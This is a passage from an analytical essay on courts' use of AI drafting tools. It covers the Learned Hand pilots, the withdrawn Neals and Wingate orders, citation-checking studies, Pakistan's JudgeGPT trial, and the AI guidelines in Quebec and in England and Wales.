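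| Court | Period | Users | Work | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Supreme Court | Since summer 2025 | Court staff | Applications for permission to appeal, civil and criminal | – |
| Los Angeles County | February 2026 to early 2027 | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Research, summaries of motions, tentative rulings | About $314,000 |
| Riverside County | Agreement signed February 2026 | Seven civil and probate attorneys | Research memos, no tentative rulings | $10,000 |

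It is unclear how much the Los Angeles test affects real cases. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, and that AI-assisted orders will get an independent review before publication. A court spokesperson later told CalMatters that the testing uses motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is months or years away from implementing such a tool. The contract allows tests on live cases. It also allows use on criminal motions to exclude evidence or reopen a conviction, but the court says it has not extended the tool beyond civil cases.

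None of the three courts appears to have published results. By 1 October 2026, the legal technology company Clio had announced that it was acquiring Learned Hand, according to Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*.

Michigan tested the software before buying it. In its announcement of the contract, Learned Hand (2025) says pilot users compared the software's output with the court's own work on past cases, but gives no figures. Agreement with past work is a limited measure. Suppose the court decided 90 of 100 old cases correctly and the software reaches the same result in 90. The software is right in all 100 if the ten disagreements are the court's ten mistakes, but in only 80 if they are all cases the court got right. A more informative test would include cases in which a higher court found an error, to see whether the software repeats it. The developers would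 have to keep the higher court's decision out of the material the software can search.

### The orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Julien Neals of New Jersey had ruled in a securities case involving the drug company CorMedix. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion attributed inaccurate quotes to the defendants, quoted passages not in the cited decisions, and reported that courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law, named parties and four other people who did not appear in the case, and made factual statements the record did not support.

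Checking each sentence against a source is a good way to catch such errors. If a draft named a person who is not in the case, the software would find no page to link to that name. Comparing a quotation with the original text would reveal a misquotation, and a reader who opens a decision can see whether the court granted the motion.

The two judges changed their procedures in different ways. In a letter about the order, Wingate (2025) says that a second law clerk must now independently review every draft before the judge sees it. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. This is a paper version of source-linking, but it would have helped more with Neals's opinion than with Wingate's order, because none of the errors the committee lists in Wingate's order concerned a precedent. To catch those errors, the second clerk would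 have to check the draft against the statute and the case record.

Neals (2025) reports a written ban on generative AI for legal research and drafting in chambers, and a stricter version of the existing review process. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research despite an unwritten ban in chambers and a separate ban by the law school. A written rule is clearer, but it may not stop someone who ignored both earlier bans. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes other judges and law professors who think courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

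Both chambers already used software to check citations, and clerks reviewed its work. The faulty drafts did harm because somebody posted them before that review. A tool that checks sentences as it writes them is harder to bypass than a later review, but it checks only text written in that tool, and the intern had used ChatGPT. A court could close this gap by having its filing system reject any order without a completed source check, whichever program produced the text.

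### How much an automatic check misses

A working link does not guarantee that the source supports the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports from the web. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, but the share of claims that passed a factual check against the source ranged from 24% to 77% across the models. Software that draws on a closed legal collection should do better than software that searches the open web, but it still has to judge whether a passage supports a claim.

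In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) measured that ability on real legal citations. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. In the hardest tests, where the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37–61% of the errors in court opinions. They often missed an error because the wrong page discussed the same general topic. The model that caught the most errors also rejected about a third of the valid citations.

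GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning did nearly as well with fewer false alarms. It caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1% of valid citations. If a ruling had 100 page citations and five were wrong, a check at those rates would flag about three of the wrong ones and 12 valid ones. The clerk would have to look up about 15 citations to find three errors, and the check would miss the other two.

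These rates may understate the models' accuracy. Three legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the intended labels only 84–88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the statement. Newer models may also do better. Other errors are easier to catch. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent search tools and 1,300 short legal texts. The agent found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Its overall scores imply that only about 41% of its alarms were correct, even though roughly a quarter of the citations contained errors. In a draft with fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

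A sentence can also be true when its linked source doesn't adequately support it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, the quotes that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported 37.1% of its claims, while the material it had read supported 85.1%. A judge who deleted every sentence with an inadequate source would therefore remove many correct statements, which is a form of under-reliance. It is better to look for a better source before deleting the sentence.

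Learned Hand says its software runs several verification passes. It may well outperform the models in these studies, but courts can't know by how much until the company publishes the software's rates of missed errors and false alarms.

### Five true sentences and a wrong ruling

Now suppose the check works perfectly. The software drafts the core of the ruling in the forklift case, and each sentence has a link.

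| Sentence in the draft | Linked source |
|---|---|
| The driver reported faulty brakes on 20 March, and the company dismissed her on 31 March. | Her report and the dismissal letter |
| Her manager testified that he decided on 3 March to dismiss her for lateness. | His testimony |
| She arrived late nine times in February. | Timesheets |
| Carrying out a dismissal decided on before a complaint is not retaliation. | A precedent |
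| A court grants summary judgment when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. | The rule on summary judgment |

The draft ends "Motion granted", but that ruling is wrong because the draft omits the email of 24 March. A judge could open every source, find that it supports the sentence linked to it, and still miss the email, because this check covers only the evidence that the draft mentions.

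Adding the email would not be enough. The software could insert "On 24 March the manager asked the personnel office about his options", link it to page 1,140 and still end with "Motion granted". The draft would contain all the important evidence, and every link would work, but a jury would still have to resolve the conflict between the email and the testimony. The mistake is in the step from the five or six sentences to the result, and no document in the file can confirm that step. *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), from the law firm Duane Morris, makes a similar point about lawyers, who need enough experience to recognise what is missing from an AI-generated argument.

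Software could help with the omission by searching in the opposite direction, from the record to the draft. The simplest version would list every exhibit that the losing side cites and mark those the draft never mentions. That would reveal the email if the driver's lawyer had cited it. A more ambitious version would look for evidence against the few factual claims on which the ruling depends. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a system that does this for scientific papers. The system divides a paper into segments of 8,000 to 10,000 characters and uses a model to extract every passage for or against a claim. At about 2,000 characters a page, the forklift record would make some 400 segments. Searching them all for every sentence in the draft would be wasteful, but a court could reasonably do it for "he decided on 3 March".

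Learned Hand's list of disputed issues might also reveal the problem if it includes the date of the decision. The judge would have to compare that list with the draft, which is a different task from clicking on links.

### Is it just another law clerk?

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, fears that an AI draft will sway an undecided judge, as a clerk's draft can. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that even a tentative decision the judge doesn't adopt becomes "your reference point".

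The court replies that clerks have long done the same work. McCormack (2026), a former chief justice of Michigan, develops this defence in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*. She argues that every objection to AI in the courthouse applies equally to clerks, whose drafts American judges have revised and signed for more than a century. She also stresses the people who wait, such as a single mother whose summary judgment motion has sat in a pile for 14 months. According to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*, Clio has since hired McCormack to run its judiciary business. She therefore now has an interest in the outcome, but her argument still deserves an answer.

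She is right about authority. If a judge may revise and sign a clerk's draft, signing a draft from software doesn't seem to be an abdication by itself. The comparison also holds for anchoring, since Hochman's example is a human assistant. But a century of clerks' drafts doesn't show that judges tested those drafts well.

The comparison holds less well for what the drafter knows about the case. A clerk who writes the forklift ruling has spent hours with the record and may mention an email that didn't make it into the draft. Scott Schlegel's clerk in Louisiana noticed that a case was moot when a careful AI memo had treated it as live. Software can answer follow-up questions, but only if the judge thinks to ask them. In Riverside, attorneys use Learned Hand to prepare memos for judges. A judge there might assume that the attorney read the whole file, even if the memo and the attorney's knowledge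 of the case both came from the same AI summary.

Six judges who use the same software may all miss the same kind of evidence, whereas six judges with different clerks will tend to get different errors. If the software handles informal emails badly, employees who rely on such emails will be at a disadvantage in all six courtrooms, and an appeals court that uses the same product may miss the evidence again. On the other hand, the company can fix a shared fault everywhere at once, and it can run the software on thousands of test files, which no court could do with a clerk. Klapper makes this argument about bias, telling CalMatters that the advantage over humans is that "we can test it". The argument is weaker because the company has not published the tests.

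Hochman sees more room for AI in summary judgment motions because they often repeat the same case law. The legal standard does repeat, but the facts differ each time, and the forklift motion depends on one email.

### A draft in the judge's own voice

No experiment seems to have tested whether judges check a draft less carefully when it imitates their own style, but there are good reasons to suspect they do. An unfamiliar phrase makes a reader slow down and ask what it means. A draft with the judge's usual headings and sentence rhythms gives the judge fewer reasons to slow down, and may feel like something the judge has already thought through. The imitation need not be perfect. McCormack recounts that Arthur Gilbert, a retired appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for two paragraphs in his style and judged them "not bad".

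Imitating the judge's style could also help. A judge who doesn't have to rewrite clumsy sentences has more time for the evidence, and may find a familiar layout easier to check. If the judge's rulings always include a paragraph on the losing side's best evidence, a missing paragraph would be obvious. But a model trained on samples of the judge's rulings will probably include that paragraph and fill it with evidence weaker than the losing side's best.

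Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether judges overlook more omissions in drafts written in their own style. They could plant omissions in a set of drafts, half in the judge's style and half in plain prose, and count how many the judges find in each half. Until somebody runs this test, a court could have the software draft in plain prose and apply the judge's style only after the judge has approved the reasons, which would remove most of the risk of overlooked omissions while keeping most of the convenience.

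Lawyers who recognise a judge's style may also take it as a sign that the judge worked through the problem personally, and be less inclined to question the ruling.

### What the parties are told

According to CalMatters, the Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document. Since Los Angeles judges must edit every draft, that rule should almost never apply to their rulings. Both courts declined to say whether plaintiffs know that the tool is being tested on their cases. State rules require judges to consider disclosure, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes interim guidance that recommends the same for federal judges. Lawyers often face stricter rules. The R Street Institute notes that the federal court for northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, although New York's state courts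 discourage such requirements.

Parties can find errors in a ruling without being told that AI was used to write it. They did so in both withdrawn orders, and told the court. Neals issued the opinion on 30 June, but the defence lawyers did not write to the court about its errors until 22 July. Above the Law (2025) reported that shareholders in another case had cited the opinion as persuasive precedent before Neals withdrew it. The forklift driver's lawyer would likewise notice if a ruling, whether or not AI had drafted it, ignored the email of 24 March. In Los Angeles, the lawyer could say so at the hearing, because a tentative ruling can still be changed.

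Disclosure matters more when the court gives few reasons. Michigan's Supreme Court uses Learned Hand on applications for permission to appeal, and courts often reject such applications in a sentence or two. If an AI summary left out the applicant's best argument, the short order would not reveal the omission, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect it.

Labeling every AI-assisted ruling might also lead losing parties to attack the use of AI instead of the reasons, and lead judges to avoid a useful tool or hide that they used it. A court could instead publish which types of case the software handles, what it does in them and how often it has failed in tests. Lawyers would then know which mistakes to look for. If the court may reject an application without full reasons, it could also send the applicant the AI summary of their arguments and allow a few days to correct it.

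## JudgeGPT in Pakistan: a randomized trial of access and training

Pakistan's trial courts have run a randomized trial of AI assistance, which the Los Angeles and Michigan courts have not. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes the trial, which included 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, from 118 district courts. The judges received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT, a training course, or both. They had good reason to want help because Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024, most of them in the trial courts.

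Training on JudgeGPT changed how much judges used it and what they used it for. Districts with more trained judges closed more cases, but nobody measured whether the trained judges were better at catching the tool's mistakes.

### Two rounds of volunteers

All the judges had volunteered. The researchers gave 1,197 of them JudgeGPT and a targeted course on using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the general course without the tool. The general course was a placebo with the same length and teacher as the targeted course, so that attending lectures would not in itself explain differences between the groups.

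The trial's design document, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), explains that the researchers assigned judges in two rounds. The first round covered 979 early volunteers, and the second 580 judges who signed up later, many after hearing about the tool.

| Volunteers | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Training began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 487 | Yes | Targeted | March 2024 |
| Early | 492 | Yes | Targeted | September 2024 |
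| Late | 218 | Yes | Targeted | February 2025 |
| Late | 180 | Yes | General | February 2025 |
| Late | 182 | No | General | February 2025 |

No early volunteer was in either comparison group, so comparing all 1,197 trained judges with the 180 or the 182 mixes the effect of training with differences between early and late volunteers. Before the trial, the early volunteers used online legal resources more and were more confident in their legal research (about 6.7 out of 10, against 6.2). The best comparison of the two courses is among the late volunteers, with only about 200 judges in each group.

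### Ten passages and six lectures

JudgeGPT is a retrieval-augmented chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Its database holds 128,292 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes. For each question, the software retrieves the ten passages with the best keyword matches. Each passage is about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and footnotes in the answer link to the passages. The model has a hidden instruction to cite only cases it has received.

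The footnotes help a judge check the law but not the facts, because the database does not contain the case file. A judge who wants a summary or chronology has to paste the documents in, and the model can process about 250 pages at once, including the recent conversation. The forklift record has 1,800 pages, so somebody would have to choose which ones to paste and might leave out page 1,140.

In the targeted course, Ash, who teaches at ETH Zurich, gave six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks. Judges also had quizzes, five home assignments that required them to use AI, and a final project. They saw examples of helpful and faulty answers, then practised research, summarising and drafting. In each task, they had to check what the tool had written against the source material.

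The course also taught judges which tasks to use AI for. It recommended improving existing text and summarising documents as useful and fairly safe. It warned against asking general legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because models are especially likely to invent answers to those.

The general course covered the limits and biases of AI too. The design document also includes a plan to show a hallucination warning inside the tool to the 180 judges who had JudgeGPT with the general course. Mehmood and colleagues don't mention this warning when they describe the group. If those judges saw it, the difference between the two groups reflects the warning as well as the courses.

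### Four times as many questions

Judges who took the targeted course logged in 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, while those who had the tool with the general course logged in 10 times and sent 25. Part of that gap may exist because many of the trained judges received the tool up to a year earlier, so it is fairer to count from the week each judge got access. By week 40, trained judges had sent more than 200 prompts each and general-course judges fewer than 50, the fourfold difference that Mehmood and colleagues stress. Homework accounts for some of the trained judges' prompts, but the gap kept growing long after the three-week course ended.

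The survey results on judges' use of AI are less clear. After the courses, trained judges were 13 percentage points more likely than the group without JudgeGPT to say they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. But among the late volunteers, the increase was 7.7 points with the targeted course and 6.8 points with the general one, and neither was statistically significant. The groups were so small that the survey could easily have missed a real difference between the courses, but the results don't confirm one.

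In the same survey, about 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used AI at least weekly. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever AI tools judges found for themselves.

The number of people who logged in to JudgeGPT at least once in a month fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, about 15% of those with an account. Some judges may have moved to newer commercial models, in which case they lost JudgeGPT's footnotes to Pakistani law.

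### From trained judges to closed cases

Pakistan publishes the number of cases closed in each district, not by each judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated each district's exposure to the training, meaning the number of its judges who began the course in March 2024 divided by the number working there in 2023. A district with 20 judges, four of them trained, has an exposure of 0.2, which is the median. The researchers then tested whether cases closed in 2024, compared with the three previous years, rose more in districts with higher exposure. Their estimate is

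additional cases per year = 9,239 × exposure.

That amounts to 1,848 additional cases at the median, or 6.3% of the 29,201 cases an average district closes in a year. MIT economist David Autor considers the gain credible, according to Telkom University's 2026 repost of the IEEE Spectrum article *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT*.

The estimate assumes that districts with many trained judges would otherwise have changed in the same way as districts with few. Randomization doesn't guarantee this, because it determined which volunteers were trained first but not how many judges in each district volunteered. If eight of a district's 20 judges sign up, about four get early training, and if two sign up, about one does. A district with many volunteers may also have an energetic chief judge who is clearing the backlog in other ways.

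Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences in caseload or staffing between high- and low-exposure districts before the trial, which is reassuring. But the national total fell by 52% in 2022, then rose by 83% in 2023 and another 50% in 2024. With such large swings, there is little reason to expect districts to move together. The researchers could reduce this problem by comparing districts with the same share of volunteers, where chance alone decided how many got early training.

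The second group of early volunteers may also distort the estimate. Those 492 judges started in September 2024, so the 2024 totals include any additional cases they closed that autumn, but the exposure figure doesn't count these judges. Districts with many judges in the first group will tend to have many in the second, so some of the effect attributed to the first group may come from the second group's work.

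The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In an appendix, Mehmood and colleagues divide the 9,239 cases by the 20 judges in an average district and get 462 additional cases a year for each trained judge, or about nine a week. That would be a third more than the average judge's previous 115 cases a month. Trained judges sent only about five prompts a week, most commonly to ask for an explanation of the law. That little use could hardly account for nine additional cases a week unless the course also changed how judges worked without the tool.

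A possible explanation is an error in the exposure figures. The paper's summary table gives exposure an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but exposure is a share of judges, so it can't be more than 1. The mistake may be only in the table, but if the same numbers went into the main analysis, a few extreme districts could have produced much of the result. The estimate does stay positive when the researchers leave out any one region, or when they replace the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, though with all the controls the logarithm version is significant only at the 10% level. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than the 6.3% estimate.

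Even if the increase is real, it can't be attributed to training alone. The court records end in December 2024, before the judges who received the tool with the general course started in February 2025, so the evidence on closed cases covers only the combined effect of the tool and training. The evidence that training itself matters is limited to use of the tool.

Before the trial, the researchers asked each judge how many cases they had decided in the last month. They could have made a simpler comparison by asking again in August 2024, when 487 judges had the tool and training and 492 were still waiting for both. Judges were assigned to these two groups at random. The answers would have been self-reported, but the comparison would not have depended on how many judges volunteered in each district.

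Mehmood and colleagues also calculate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent on running it. The estimate assumes that eight judges with the tool can do the work of ten without it, which relies on the doubtful gain of a third per judge. It also leaves out the cost of the people who built and maintain the system. The researchers acknowledge that they observed no court saving money this way.

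### Appeals and the quality of the writing

Appeals per closed case did not rise, as they might have if judges had closed cases faster by deciding them carelessly. The average district had 19.4 appeals per 1,000 closed cases, and at median exposure the rate fell by about 0.17, a drop significant only at the 10% level. Because districts closed more cases, the estimates imply that total appeals rose by about 5%.

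The stable appeal rate is mildly reassuring, but it would miss many bad decisions because a losing party has to notice an error and have the money to contest it. If the forklift driver's lawyer overlooked the email of 24 March, the lawyer would not appeal on the ground that the ruling overlooked it too. Appeals also lag behind rulings, so a sudden rise in closed cases can make the rate look low for a while. How often higher courts overturn the decisions would be a better measure, but Mehmood and colleagues expect measuring it to take several years.

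The researchers also used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to compare judgments by the same judge from before and after the course and choose the better one on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% for judges without the tool.

The 17-point gap is uncertain. It comes from 259 judges, about a sixth of those in the trial, and is significant only at the 10% level. A more robust test could not rule out that access to the tool had no effect on quality with either course. Part of the gap comes from the group without the tool. If the quality of that group's judgments had not changed, the model should have chosen the later ones about half the time, but it chose them 42% of the time.

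The choice of judgments may explain some of this. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), describes a plan to use a random sample from the judicial academy, but the researchers instead collected judgments that judges submitted through the courses. A judge might have sent in a favourite old judgment and whatever recent one was at hand, or taken special care over the recent one because a teacher would read it.

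To check the model's scores, two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared 90 of the pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. By that standard, the model is almost as good as a second lawyer, but neither is very reliable, since random choices would agree 50% of the time.

The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the model's mistakes favour one group. Judges with the tool and targeted training submitted later judgments with more AI-written text, about 8.5 percentage points above the 15% in the group without it. If GPT-5-mini gives higher ratings to prose that resembles its own, it would overrate those judgments. The researchers could test this with their existing data by reporting how often the two lawyers preferred the later judgment in each group.

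A more basic limit is that the model and the lawyers saw only the judgments. A clear, well-organised ruling for the warehouse company would score well on all the criteria, and nobody would know that the record contained an email supporting the other side.

### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are the most informative part of the trial because they record what judges did with the tool rather than what they reported doing. Mehmood and colleagues had an LLM sort the conversations of 805 judges by task. It also labelled the judge's main intention, using only the judge's prompts. The percentages are averages across judges.

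| What the judge wanted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| **Task** | |
| Answer to an open legal question | 39.7% |
| Improvement of existing text | 16.7% |
| New text, such as an order or judgment | 15.2% |
| Statutes or precedents | 11.8% |
| Help deciding a specific case | 7.8% |
| Summary of, or answers about, a supplied document | 4.2% |
| Critique of an argument or draft | 1.5% |
| **Intention** | |
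| Learn about the law | 54.8% |
| Hand over a substantive part of the work | 18.1% |
| Have the tool carry out what the judge had already decided | 17.2% |
| Get feedback on the judge's own work | 3.8% |

The two groups of categories overlap. A judge who writes "the defendant is acquitted, draft the order" wants new text but has already decided the case. If a judge instead supplies only the facts and asks for a judgment, the judge hands over the decision as well as the drafting, which the researchers call "substantive AI delegation". In one of their examples of help with a decision, a judge described two brothers' dispute over a business, including what each claimed, and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

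Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is true of most conversations, but judges handed over part of the reasoning, the decision or the writing in 18.1%, which is a lot for a court. If heavy and light users delegated at similar rates, that is roughly 24,000 of the about 135,000 conversations recorded up to May 2026. The logs don't show how many of the answers ended up in rulings, and the paper doesn't report a human check of the conversation labels.

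Compared with judges who had the tool and the general course, trained judges used a larger share of their conversations to improve text and summarise documents, and a smaller share to ask open legal questions. This matches their training. They also seem to have made the decision themselves more often, then told the tool to carry it out. According to the repost on Telkom University's site, training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation, though the paper's text gives no figure for the drop.

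Trained judges can delegate in a smaller share of their prompts and still delegate more in total, because they used the tool much more. Suppose a judge who took the general course sends 50 prompts and delegates in 12 of them, while a trained judge sends 200 and delegates in 32. The share falls from 24% to 16%, but the number of delegated questions nearly triples. A court that wants fewer untested conclusions should track both the number and the percentage.

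### Does training make judges think?

Training fits the definition of a cognitive intervention only loosely, because it doesn't add a step between drafting and signing. Judges have to remember to apply it months later, when they have a full docket and nobody is watching.

The best reason to count it is that use shifted towards improving text. A judge who pastes in a draft has usually worked out the reasons already, much as in a decide-first order, and the model then corrects the grammar of an argument the judge had to construct. This also avoids the problem in Shenzhen, where judges decide first but the model writes the reasons. But it works only if the judge wrote the draft, and a judge could also paste in text from a clerk or another chatbot.

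In the earlier inequality, choosing safer tasks raises *a*, the share of outputs that are right. That is useful, and possibly the easiest way to reduce errors, but it is different from raising *c*, the share of wrong outputs that the judge corrects. Based on the logs, training seems to have raised *a*. The course's verification exercises were meant to raise *c*, but the trial did not measure whether they did.

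Judges asked the tool to evaluate an argument or draft in only 1.5% of conversations. If the course had included an exercise like the one in Schlegel's workflow, where judges ask for the best argument against their own conclusion, a rise in that figure would have been good evidence that they kept doing this after the course. Mehmood and colleagues report an increase in polishing and summarising, neither of which tests a conclusion.

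Summarising may also be riskier than the course implied, because a summary can leave things out. One judge in the trial told IEEE Spectrum that they now ask JudgeGPT for the "crux" of a precedent instead of reading ten pages of it. A judge who does this will rarely find out what the summary omitted, even though the footnote leads to the full text.

Nukta's *Use of AI in courts* reports that Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to take a "trust-but-verify" approach to AI and has warned about automation bias. The trial's platform records cover logins, IP addresses and chats, so they show how often judges used the tool but not how often they opened a footnote. Counting those clicks would be easy, but it would be an imperfect measure of verification because a judge can open a source without reading it.

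A direct test would not have been much harder, since every group already had assignments to complete. The researchers could have given all the late volunteers the same case file and two AI-written summaries, one accurate and one missing an important document, and asked them to correct any mistakes. That would have measured how often judges fixed the faulty summary and how often they introduced errors into the accurate one. With 218 judges from the targeted course and 180 from the general one, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points if around half the judges normally found the omission. Repeating the exercise a year later would have shown how quickly the skill fades.

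Courts with a large backlog may still prefer training to checkpoints, because most of the time it requires is spent only once. The lectures took nine hours, whereas a five-minute check on each of 115 cases would take a Pakistani judge more than nine hours every month. A court could combine the two by training all its judges and requiring checks only for conversations in which a judge asks the tool what to decide. The researchers' software already identifies those conversations afterwards. If it could do so while the judge was still typing, JudgeGPT could prompt the judge for a provisional answer before giving its own.

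## Court rules in Quebec and in England and Wales

Pakistan's course taught judges to check what AI had written, but nothing required them to do so afterwards. A court rule can impose that duty and takes little effort to write. In 2026, the judiciaries of Quebec and of England and Wales both wrote rules to address the risk of judges relying on unchecked AI output. Quebec's courts told judges to keep AI out of their reasoning altogether, while the judiciary of England and Wales accepts AI support as long as a judge checks and approves the output.

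### Invented authorities in Quebec

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a judgment of Quebec's Superior Court cited case law that did not exist. National's *Where’s the source for this?* reports that the judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case, and that the defendants are appealing on the ground that it includes fake Supreme Court of Canada cases. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

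A fake case in a judgment doesn't prove that the judge used AI, because the judge may have copied it from a party's brief. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that by 4 November a database listed 284 Canadian decisions noting a misuse of AI. In 230 of them, someone had cited nonexistent decisions. Most of these cases involved people without a lawyer.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that had rejected a residential care provider's claim for about $1.2 million as too late. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the arbitrator had cited three non-existent court cases, a fake article, a non-existent award and a real decision that did not support his point.

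Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had given up his role as decision-maker, according to Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026). A commenter posting under the article in the arbitrator's name disputes this, saying that he wrote the whole award alone, that the reasoning was complete in itself, and that the references came later. If so, the arbitrator decided first and then looked for support, and a reader of the award could not have known.

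BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) reads the ruling as also setting guidelines for judges' decisions. That reading goes a little too far, because Sheehan relied on the parties' agreement to have a particular arbitrator decide the case personally, and parties don't choose their judge.

### What a Quebec judge may still do

On 4 September, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced common guidelines. The operative lines are in section 4 of Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the four chief judges signed on 31 August. In translation, AI "must not be used" if the purpose or effect is to:

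- determine the legal outcome;
- assess credibility or interpret disputed facts;
- interpret how relevant the facts are;
- formulate the reasons for a decision.

Section 5 permits a few secondary uses of AI. Judges may ask for a chronology of facts they have already identified, a strictly descriptive summary, or a search within a specified document. They may also have AI correct or rephrase their own text, but not draft judgments. This exclusion matters because many judges would probably most like to use AI to polish their rulings. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports the bar on draft judgments among the confidentiality rules, but section 5 also states it separately, so using a secure tool would not be enough to lift it.

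The chief judges distinguish descriptive selection from normative selection. Descriptive selection reports what people said or wrote, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do that. In the forklift case, an AI chronology could include "Manager testifies that he decided on 3 March" but not "Manager decides to dismiss". No other rule or proposal discussed so far makes this distinction as clearly.

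The line is harder to apply to a summary, because software can't reduce 1,800 pages to two without some assessment of what is relevant. The permitted search is more useful. A judge could search for every message from the manager to the personnel office in March, which requires no assessment of the evidence and would probably find page 1,140.

The confidentiality rules may prevent even that. Judges should not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case or legally protected information, and the permitted uses must involve no confidential or identifiable data. But the facts a judge has picked out for a chronology closely resemble notes on a pending case, and the manager's emails identify him. According to the guidelines' annex, very little material connected with deliberation falls outside these categories. Until the courts have a secure tool of their own, judges can therefore use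 AI for much less than the list of permitted uses suggests.

### Approved tools and a steering group

On 9 October, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). He was due to become Master of the Rolls, the country's senior civil judge, shortly afterwards. The statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who introduce AI. Under it, AI tools may not decide cases or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", as quoted by Legal Cheek.

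The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output that goes into judicial work, and stays fully accountable for it (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access.

Scottish Legal News' *England* describes a steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge, that must assess the legal, ethical and security issues before any new product or use goes ahead. Pilots have included summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis. They also tested how much human checking the output needed, but the news reports give no results.

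For the individual judge, the more important text is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025). It states that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." It lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI but does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis. It advises against analysis on the grounds that current public chatbots don't produce convincing reasoning, a claim that was already debatable in 2025 and is harder to defend now.

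The two sets of rules compare as follows.

| Question | Quebec | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the rules? | Judges | Judges, clerks, assistants and other staff |
| May AI write the reasons? | No | It may not displace the judge's reasoning |
| May AI summarise evidence? | Only descriptively, without identifiable data | Yes, with care |
| What must the judge check? | All generated content, at its source | Every output; the judge must also read the underlying documents |
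| Must the judge record a view first? | Optional | No such step in the guidance |
| Which tools? | No approved tool yet | Approved tools only |

Quebec's rules don't cover court staff. This is a serious gap, since an intern and a law clerk used AI on the two faulty American orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew. Other Canadian courts have the same gap. In Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts reported rules on how law clerks may use AI.

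### The judge with a decision to make

Suppose the judge in the forklift case leans towards the company and must follow Quebec's rules. The judge must personally explain in writing why no jury could disbelieve the manager, and may get stuck partway, which would be a warning that the conclusion may be wrong. A Shenzhen judge, whose software writes the reasons, no longer gets that warning. The Quebec ban therefore affects how judges think, although the chief judges justify it by saying that judging is a human function.

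The ban also excludes some of the better ways to test a conclusion. A judge who asks AI for the strongest argument against the company is asking for substantive legal reasoning, which the guidelines advise against. So the ban would rule out Schlegel's "alignment test" and an opposing draft, even for a judge who had already written a complete ruling by hand. It would probably also rule out Braswell's checkpoint on assumed facts.

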